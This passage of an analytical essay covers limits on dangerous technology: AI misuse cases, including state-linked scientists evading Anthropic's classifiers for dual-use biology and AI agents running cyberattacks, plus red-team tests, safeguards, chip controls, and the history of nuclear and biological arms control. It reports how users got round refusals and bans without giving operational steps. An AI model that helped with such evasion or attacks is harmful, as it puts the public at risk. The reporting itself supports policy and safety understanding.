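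| Collection and optimization of venom toxins, with painkillers as the stated goal | State-supported program | Mostly allowed it |
| Computer redesign of toxins | National research program | Mostly allowed it |

The amount of help varied widely. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic judged that the older models involved gave mainly clerical help. In the smallpox-family case, a newer model drafted an entire grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. That work aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

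Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that legitimate research could explain all five cases. The pathogens are current threats to public health, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself, and the American military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. Koblentz said the published facts couldn't show whether the work was connected to a weapons program. He would want to know about the researchers' publications, their funding, and other evidence that the country has such a program. The effort to hide could be a warning sign, but it could equally mean that scientists wanted the best tools and lived in a country where those tools weren't available.

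Anthropic does not consider the cases evidence of an imminent biological threat. It also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its stronger claim is that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls to do dual-use work. The company has a commercial interest here, since it competes with Chinese developers and wants the public to trust its safeguards, but the claim is consistent with Koblentz's innocent explanation.

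### What it means that the users were scientists

Joy's extreme individual does not appear in these cases, but that doesn't show that such people aren't asking AI for help. Anthropic chose its examples because they were notable, and a search of state institutions would not find a lone extremist. The company also thinks that people who openly state a harmful purpose tend to be unsophisticated, and that its filters would probably stop them. The report might have left out such refusals even if there were many.

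The cases strengthen the argument for studying trained people as well as novices. These scientists already had colleagues and, in some cases, apparently the laboratories and the viruses. AI could save them time writing proposals and analyzing data, which would let them attempt more experiments.

Even users without malicious intent can create danger, since someone else can steal or accidentally release a virus that researchers altered to understand it. Scientists may also be wrong about the purpose of their work. Anthropic notes that the Soviet bioweapons program employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

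A research institute's links to the state both help and hinder restraint. Outsiders can put pressure on the institute through its funders and its government, but it can also afford to look for another supplier when one company refuses to help.

### Attacks on computer networks

Computer crime looks more like what Joy predicted. In the cyber cases Anthropic investigated, individuals with political or criminal motives and a state spy each attacked many victims at once, in campaigns that a year earlier would have required many skilled people. One group broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. But these attackers wanted money or secrets, so their success is little evidence of how many people want mass destruction.

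The UK government's AI Security Institute provides the clearest measurement of what the newest models can do. It tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026, a model completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed.

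| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate of at least about 78 percent under the same conditions.

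The conditions favored the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result means that safeguards and defenders now matter much more, because an attacker's lack of skill no longer offers much protection. It doesn't mean that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

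### Why recovery is faster in cyberspace

An AI model's success at hacking doesn't show that it would be equally capable in biology. OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to seek ideas for new biological threats from GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual restrictions. Turner reports that they found it weak at combining known concepts into anything novel. The model can try an attack on a computer thousands of times and find out at once whether it worked, but it can't get such quick feedback in biology outside a laboratory.

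People also recover from the two kinds of attack at very different speeds. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread by itself around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. The shipping company Maersk, one of the worst hit, reinstalled about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days, according to its chairman. Covid-19 vaccines arrived unusually fast, yet nearly eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020 and the first authorization of a fully tested vaccine, in Britain. By the end of 2020 about 1.8 million people had died, by official counts, and most people in the world were still waiting for a dose.

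Computers can run again from clean copies after a cyberattack, but after a biological attack each person has to acquire immunity separately, and deaths are permanent. Some cyberattacks also do irreversible harm, since stolen medical records can't be made private again and a long power failure can kill people. But the victims of most cyberattacks can investigate them and prepare for the next one, and this kind of learning made long-run survival possible in the mathematical models.

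### Refusal and monitoring

AI companies try to stop misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by running classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic found that its classifiers worked well in the areas they were built for, which is why the chikungunya request failed and the bird flu researcher had to use weaker models. Only one misuse case in its report, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved the company's Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. Those models are also newer, so people have had less time to misuse them.

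The other three biology cases show where filters stop being useful. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known biological weapons, not to judge expert research on new compounds. A request about a toxin may look the same whether the user wants to make a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't allow the beneficial use and block the harmful one when it can't identify the user's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are much less worried about AI, had made nearly the same argument about persuasive emails and fraud.

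Safeguards also differ between companies. Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-supported watchdog, sent more than 2,300 terrorism-related requests to 27 models, and 32 percent produced "genuinely usable" information, according to the German broadcaster DW. Someone looking for help needs only one model to answer. If each request had an independent 32 percent chance of success, a person who tried five models would have an 85 percent chance of getting at least one usable answer. In covert tests of common AI platforms, US government investigators also obtained attack plans they considered viable, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in November. However, the uplift trials found that a usable answer is still a long way from a successful attack.

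Monitoring can help even when refusal fails, because the company can identify who is asking and warn others. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya work in May and informed governments and other AI companies, but the operator was back within days. Another ban ended the access of a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system kept running on the service's own machines. Monitoring is therefore most valuable against projects that need an AI model's help for a long time.

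Developers do all of this voluntarily. Gounder reports that Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the cases but stressed that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for biological risks. A company under commercial pressure could weaken its filters without breaking any such rule.

### Limits on who gets access

If a company can't tell a user's intent from a question, it can check who the user is. Anthropic now argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through trusted access programs, which check users and their institutions before loosening restrictions for them. Companies can also limit access to cyber abilities by letting defenders use a model before the public can.

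Identity checks would keep out most extremists who have no institution behind them, but would do less to stop the scientists in the five cases, who had genuine credentials. To screen them, a program would have to judge their governments' intentions as well as their competence. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would have passed almost any test of scientific legitimacy. Strict rules would also shut out honest researchers in the countries where some of these diseases circulate, even though they are among the best placed to notice an outbreak.

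Access limits seem more effective at preventing copying. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one, which costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose between May and July 2026. Anthropic says the copy doesn't inherit the original's safeguards but does inherit its abilities, even in biology, which hardly comes up in the exchanges. It saw no such attempts against Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. But a company that wants to sell a model to millions of people can't limit access to it for long.

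### Slowing development itself

Refusals and access limits apply to models that already exist, but some people want to delay the development of more powerful ones. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. More than 30,000 people signed it.

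No leading laboratory paused, although biologists had previously agreed to moratoria on their own work. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced a new AI company that July. But the letter helped make extreme risks from AI a normal subject of political debate. Later that year the British government held an international summit on AI safety and founded the institute that built Zero Energy, though it is unclear how much the letter contributed to either.

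In October 2025 the same organization published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be safe and the public strongly supported building it. This demand is more ambitious and gathered an unusually broad political coalition, but it hasn't stopped any leading company either. Its threshold may also be too high to prevent misuse. A model doesn't have to outperform people at everything to break into a company's network, so developers could obey the prohibition and still release models that help attackers.

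Companies have made narrower promises of their own. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" cyber threshold if, for example, it can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. When early tests of GPT-6.2 Astra could not rule this out, OpenAI expanded its testing of safeguards and security. It then rated the model Critical and released it in mid-November, so the threshold changed the precautions but did not prevent the release. Anthropic likewise tightened its biological safeguards when it could no longer show that its models were too weak to help a sophisticated user, and it kept releasing new models.

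These policies are useful because taking precautions before release is easier than fixing problems afterward. But a company that sets its own threshold, tests its own model and profits from the release has a conflict of interest. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls for government reviews to replace voluntary consultation between companies and officials.

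Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals that Congress was considering in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
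- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

None of these proposals is law, so they have changed nothing yet. Only the SAFE AI Act would directly let the government slow AI development, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. That is more than twice as long as AI models took to progress from the AI Security Institute's small network to its hardest one.

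### What if other developers don't hold back?

When Claude refused the chikungunya researchers, the platform they used began sending such requests to another company's model. This illustrates an obvious objection to restraint by a single developer, which is that users can turn to another. Anthropic lost a user, but its refusal may have hindered that user very little. Gounder notes that Anthropic didn't disclose whether the other model answered.

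Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Its developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and people can remove its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 analysis by the AI Security Institute, found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. One long test run cost roughly $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

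If that gap holds, people will be able to download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability between mid-March and mid-June 2027. The institute warns that this could take longer, because open models may not repeat the large jumps that closed models made in 2026. Its measurements cover only cyber abilities, and the gap in biology may differ.

A few months is much less than the five years von Neumann allowed for military secrecy, but in that time a software company with early access to a strong model can find and repair flaws in its software before attackers have the same tool. A hospital that needs two years to replace old equipment benefits little. Restricting a strong model also helps when people switch to a weaker one, since Anthropic estimated that the bird flu researcher got substantially less help than a stronger model would have given. The benefit of one developer's restraint is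 therefore roughly the difference between its model and the best unrestricted alternative, for as long as that difference lasts.

Governments could make the difference last longer by controlling chips. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialized processors in data centers that consume as much electricity as a city. Very few companies can make the processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Sandberg associates successful bans with large, visible infrastructure like this, and it is why Barnett and Scher think an international halt could be enforced. Joy was wrong, at least about the most advanced AI, to expect that the new technologies would need only knowledge.

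*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, shows how much the chip bottleneck matters. The group estimated in November that one of China's largest AI data centers has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The comparison covers only two sites, and Chinese developers can also use other data centers and foreign chips.

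Cyber ability does not seem to depend on chips alone, since the gap in ability is small despite such a large gap in computing capacity. The leading open-weight models that the AI Security Institute tested were Chinese, and they were only months behind. Distillation may partly explain this, because it lets a developer benefit from computing that somebody else paid for. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer chips. Controls on chips may therefore hold back the most advanced models for years while older abilities keep spreading.

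Controls on chips do even less once a model is public, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A government would have to act before the developer published the weights. It could use a licensing law to stop the release of a dangerous model trained in its own country. For a model trained abroad, it would need either an agreement with the other country or enough control over the chip supply to prevent the training.

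The choke point also gives no leverage over the countries that control it. American companies train the strongest models and have the chips. Export controls can slow their Chinese competitors, but slowing the American companies would require a decision by the US government, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would provide for one.

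## The record of restraint by states: nuclear and biological weapons

Governments have tried to restrain both nuclear and biological weapons, and the two cases are useful to compare because the conditions were nearly opposite. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants, and international inspectors check on most of the countries that have promised not to build them. Governments can develop biological weapons in buildings that look like vaccine factories, and the treaty that bans these weapons has no inspectors.

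### Kennedy's forecast

On March 21, 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25, which he called the greatest possible danger.

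Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 percent of them American or Russian.

Kennedy qualified his fear with "unless we are successful", and he was arguing for a treaty at the time. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial test ban that summer, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968. Because states did adopt some restraint, later events can't disprove his forecast of what would happen without it. Kennedy had made an earlier forecast without that condition. Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes him as expecting 10, 15 or 20 nations to have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964.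 If he meant actual weapons, he was badly wrong, since China's first test that October brought the total to five.

The spread of nuclear weapons has also slowed. Six countries (China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea) acquired them between 1963 and 2006, or about one every seven years. No other country appears to have done so in the twenty years since. If the old rate had continued, the chance of a gap this long would have been about 6 percent. Six cases are too few to be sure of the rate, but the slowdown is probably not due to chance alone.

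### Why so few countries have the bomb

The simplest explanation is that fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium) is hard to make. This explains why no private group has produced any, but it is a much weaker explanation for governments, because every state with a civilian nuclear industry is capable of making the material, as SIPRI points out. Germany and Japan have had the expertise for decades and have no bomb. A rich country could still build one, but the program would take years and be hard to hide.

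The NPT takes advantage of that delay. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognized nuclear powers to work toward disarmament. A member government that wants a bomb must then either hide the work from inspectors or expel them, and expelling them warns other countries. North Korea is the only country that joined the treaty, left it and built a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

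The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is less impressive than it looks, because countries that don't want nuclear weapons are more likely to join. Inspections can also fail. The IAEA inspected sites in Iraq for years without finding its secret nuclear weapons program, which came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many countries have since accepted more intrusive inspections.

American security guarantees gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea less reason to want their own weapons. They also gave the United States leverage, which it used in the 1970s to press South Korea and Taiwan to stop secret nuclear work. But Sweden, which was officially neutral and had no such guarantee, also gave up a serious program. Swedes had debated it publicly for years, and opponents cited its cost, the danger of becoming a target and the growing international norm against new nuclear states.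 The norm's effect is hard to isolate because the other reasons also favored giving up the program.

Luck also played a part. Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear programs to each other's inspectors after military rule ended in both countries, and no nonproliferation policy had caused those transitions. Scarcity seems to have been necessary for the overall result, because without it neither inspectors nor allies would have had time to act, but it was clearly not sufficient.

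### Countries that stopped

Governments have undertaken or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas reports in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so between 71 and 76 percent of those programs have not left their country with an arsenal. Because the count includes programs that were only considered, some may have involved giving up very little.

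Maas thinks that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that governments built and forget those they didn't. People may also assume that abandoned projects could never have worked. His examples include Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. His list is good evidence against the claim that people build everything they can, but weaker evidence that they will give up something they badly want, since it also includes French hovertrains and a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit.

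South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given up all of them. It had six bombs when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ordered their destruction. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, but de Klerk did not reveal until March 1993 that the bombs had existed. The IAEA then checked the records and concluded that the program was over.

South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear weapons came at an unusually favorable moment. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government wanted to escape its isolation. Critics also suspect that white leaders did not want a government led by the African National Congress to inherit the bombs. The case shows that a country can give up nuclear weapons even after building them, but it does not show that anyone could have persuaded South Africa to do so ten years earlier.

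Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up the Soviet warheads on their territory by the end of 1996. Ukraine received assurances about its borders in return, but Russia invaded it in 2014 and 2022. Libya abandoned its nuclear program in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Nuclear weapons might not have protected either government, and Ukraine never had independent control of the warheads. Still, other governments may conclude from these cases that disarmament is dangerous, and North Korea has cited Libya to justify keeping its weapons.

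### The treaty system in 2026

The number of nuclear states has not changed, but the agreements that helped keep it low have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear states are modernizing their forces and that the long decline in the total number of warheads will probably reverse. China is expanding its arsenal fastest, and France has ordered an increase in its own. Several European countries, including Germany, want French or British nuclear protection to supplement America's. Countries that no longer trust such protection could eventually want their own weapons.

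In May 2026, the NPT's five-yearly review conference failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". That may be too strong, since members also stressed their general support for the treaty, which stays in force without a final document.

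Iran is the more immediate danger. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025, and inspectors have not been allowed into the damaged sites since. The IAEA can no longer verify what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The agency's head has estimated that this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Iran says its program is peaceful.

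The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 in September to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and because both have a veto in the Council, action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iranian officials offered to resume inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Meanwhile, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster PressTV, described a bill to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members of parliament were still debating withdrawal in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

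The attacks may have delayed an Iranian bomb by destroying equipment. But SIPRI argues that they undermined nonproliferation by ending continuous monitoring. The missing uranium illustrates the problem, because enforcing nuclear restraint depends on tracking such material.

### What nuclear restraint does about individuals

No private group is known to have had a nuclear weapon, although both al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo were interested in one. Unlike the "easy nukes" Bostrom imagines, which would need only common materials, real nuclear weapons need material from a few large plants under government control, so whatever restrains governments also restrains everyone else. An extreme individual could get a weapon only if a government lost one or the material for one.

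Every additional nuclear state is another place where a private group could get a weapon or enough material to make one. If each state had a 0.1 percent chance per year of losing either to such a group, the chance of at least one loss over fifty years would be 36 percent with nine nuclear states and 71 percent with 25. Kennedy was worried about wars between governments, but limiting the number of nuclear states also makes theft less likely.

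The true rate of such losses is unknown. The ten countries that have built nuclear weapons have had them for a combined 540 years or so, without any known loss of this kind. With 95 percent confidence, that record rules out only rates above about 0.55 percent per country per year. At that rate, nine countries would have a 92 percent chance of at least one loss in the next fifty years. The good record, though reassuring about the past, therefore can't justify relaxing security.

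Dismantling nuclear weapons does not eliminate the material in them. South Africa kept the uranium from its bombs and stored it at the Pelindaba nuclear site. In 2007, armed men broke into the site and shot an employee, but left without any uranium.

Nuclear knowledge spreads more easily than nuclear material. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took uranium enrichment designs from his job in the Netherlands in the 1970s, helped Pakistan build its bomb, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In August 2001 two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan, though the meeting had no known result. Khan's customers were governments, and even they needed large plants and many years to use what he sold them, while a private group with the same designs would still have lacked uranium.

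### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Joy took this decision as his model for relinquishment, but the United States gave up little. Officials doubted that biological weapons would be reliable in war, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads hardly needed another way to threaten mass destruction. Weaker countries stood to gain more from a cheap weapon, so the United States had a selfish reason to discourage everyone from developing one.

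The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but allows work on dangerous organisms for protective or other peaceful purposes. An experiment's legality can therefore depend on the government's purpose, which an inspector might be unable to determine even with full access to the laboratory. The convention does not provide for routine inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

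Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheaters while exposing the secrets of companies and biodefense laboratories. The talks have resumed in a working group that members created in 2022, whose seven topics include compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The group is supposed to finish in December 2026, but at its August session it adopted only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

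### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on the first day and was one of the three governments that kept its official texts. Soon afterward, it secretly began a huge expansion of its biological weapons program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, later said that more than 60,000 people worked in the whole program at its height in the 1980s.

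The first public sign of the Soviet biological weapons program was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson, who had argued for Nixon's renunciation, investigated this explanation in the 1980s and found it plausible. He and his colleagues could not visit the city and map where the victims had been until after the Soviet Union collapsed. By then, President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible. They found that nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

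Defectors revealed the size of the program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. Yeltsin ordered the program closed that year. Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its facilities, but the visits stopped after a few years, and outsiders never got into the main military laboratories.

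Inspections might have exposed the Soviet program earlier, though its civilian institutes offered good cover. They might also have calmed Soviet fears. A suspicious rival has little reason to copy restraint it cannot check, and Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon had ended the American program and assumed it had continued in secret.

The case is discouraging for efforts to detect extreme individuals. Tens of thousands of people worked in the program, one accident killed dozens of civilians, and foreign intelligence services were watching, yet outsiders had no conclusive evidence for about 15 years. A person working alone doesn't need a large institute that satellites could photograph and has no colleagues who might defect. Neighbors and relatives are more likely than a foreign government to notice such a person, but the Palm Springs case suggests they may not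 report what they see.

### What state programs leave behind

A government's biological weapons program can also remain dangerous after it ends. When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists lost much of their income. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded a center in Moscow to pay them for civilian research, largely to keep them from selling their skills abroad. No known attack by a private group has involved a scientist or material from the Soviet program, which suggests that the effort helped or that few of the scientists were tempted.

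While South Africa was building nuclear bombs, it also ran a secret chemical and biological program under the military doctor Wouter Basson, despite belonging to the Biological Weapons Convention. After the program closed, American and British officials worried about Basson's visits to Libya, and Nelson Mandela's government put him back on the military's payroll to monitor him. In 1997, the police found trunks full of program documents that he was supposed to have destroyed. Although South Africa is a model of nuclear disarmament, its experience shows how hard it is to end a biological program completely.

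Governments can forget that they hold dangerous pathogens. In 2014, American government scientists found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington. If the FBI is right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker got his material from a defensive program that the Biological Weapons Convention allows.

Ending offensive programs reduces these dangers, because a government that stops making weapons also stops training people to make them. The convention also obliges its members to outlaw private biological weapons. The United States implements it through a law that makes it a crime to possess a toxin for use as a weapon, which prosecutors used against Levenderis in the Ohio ricin case. But neither measure stops someone who learns biology at a university and does not care about the law.

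### Did the norm hold anyway?

Supporters of the Biological Weapons Convention can reply that the norm against these weapons has held well without inspectors. No government appears to have used them on a large scale in war since Japan did in the Second World War. The convention has 190 members. No country openly claims a right to biological weapons, and even the Soviet Union went to great trouble to hide its program.

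The comparison with chemical weapons supports this reply. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and a well-equipped inspectorate, which oversaw the destruction of every declared stockpile by 2023. Yet SIPRI notes that Syria used chemical weapons several times after joining. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, has apparently not seen such repeated violations on the battlefield.

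Military value may explain the different records of chemical and biological weapons better than morality does. Chemical weapons act quickly on a particular place, which can be useful in a war, while a contagious disease can spread to the attacker's own side. Recent withdrawals from the treaty against antipersonnel mines also suggest that a norm weakens when the weapon is useful. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left in 2025 and early 2026 because they feared Russia. No country has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but its members don't seem to think that spreading a contagious disease would help them defend their borders.

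The absence of use is also weak evidence that no hidden programs exist. The US State Department has concluded that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs, which both governments deny. The Soviet Union prepared its biological weapons for an all-out war that never happened, so fear of nuclear retaliation may have prevented their use as much as any taboo did.

The norm against biological weapons probably made them rarer. It gave officials who opposed them an argument, and it forced cheaters to work in secret, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found makes such programs less effective. But the norm works on people who care about their reputation, career or conscience, and extreme individuals may care about none of these. It could still lead the people around them to call the police or refuse to help.

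### When restraint between states works

Four conditions seem to have helped restraint: few actors could build the weapon, their facilities were visible, an essential input was scarce, and the weapon had little military value or a good substitute. These conditions overlap with Sandberg's criteria for successful bans. Two weapons are too few to establish how much each condition matters, but the table shows which ones apply, with separate entries for training advanced AI and for using a model that people can already download.

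| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Training the strongest AI | Running a published AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable actors | Yes | Fewer than one might expect today, but probably growing | Yes | No |
| Visible facilities | Mostly | No | Yes | No |
| Scarce input | Yes, fissile material | Only in part | Yes, advanced chips | No |
| Low value or a good substitute | No | Yes for nuclear powers, no for someone who wants a plague | No | No |

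Efforts to restrain nuclear weapons had some success even with governments that wanted them, because other states could see what those governments were doing, deny them material and threaten them. Restraint on biological weapons worked mainly with governments that had little interest in them, and it failed with the Soviet Union, which wanted them. An extreme individual seeking a biological weapon would be both highly motivated and hard to detect. The history of treaties therefore gives little reason to expect promises between governments to be enough. Since no necessary input for biological weapons is naturally scarce, it might help to make one hard to get, for instance by having all companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders.

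Because of the chip bottleneck, training the strongest AI looks more like making fissile material. But the last row of the table shows a serious difficulty. Maas observes in Verfassungsblog that past restraint was easier when a technology took long to develop, had an uncertain payoff and earned no profits along the way, and when one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. He finds these features weak or absent in AI. Developers can sell each new model while they work on the next one, so giving up the final product also means giving up current income.

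The NPT offers one way around this difficulty, since it did not require the five recognized nuclear powers to disarm first. A similar agreement on AI could let the leading countries continue while limiting everyone else. It would be unpopular and would do nothing about misuse unless those countries also agreed on which models their companies could publish.

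## The record of restraint by scientists: from recombinant DNA to mirror life

Scientists have sometimes given up experiments before any government told them to. If they can do this reliably, some dangerous capabilities will arrive late or never, which will delay or prevent their misuse. Two collections of cases give some idea of how often people pass up a technology they could have pursued.

### Lists of technologies nobody pursued

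Matthijs Maas, who studied the abandoned nuclear weapons programs, also keeps a longer list of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, limited or dropped a technology. He subjectively rates how strong the restraint was in each case and how well its lessons might transfer to advanced AI, and he acknowledges that many of the cases need much more analysis.

The list in Maas's Verfassungsblog essay mixes deliberate restraint with delays that did not come from caution. Japan's shoguns deliberately restricted firearms for 250 years. But nobody introduced the flying shuttle, a simple improvement to the loom, until 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, and English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

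AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower definition. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers look for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would mostly fall on others. They found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, and set out to record how much value the actor gave up in each promising case and why.

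They have investigated only three cases, according to AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, and list eleven more as plausible.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main source of resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
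| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic | Ethics boards that review medical research |

The ranges are wide, and scientists did much of the resisting only in the first case. The last two cases also show that restraint can kill people. Grace (2022) gives a similar example in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria were killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

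### Did anyone hold back?

Skeptics object that people dropped many of these technologies because they were expensive or useless, so dropping them took no restraint. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought gasoline cars were more masculine. A simpler explanation is that batteries of the time stored too little energy for long journeys. Nuclear power is harder to classify, since it became expensive partly because of safety rules that its opponents had demanded.

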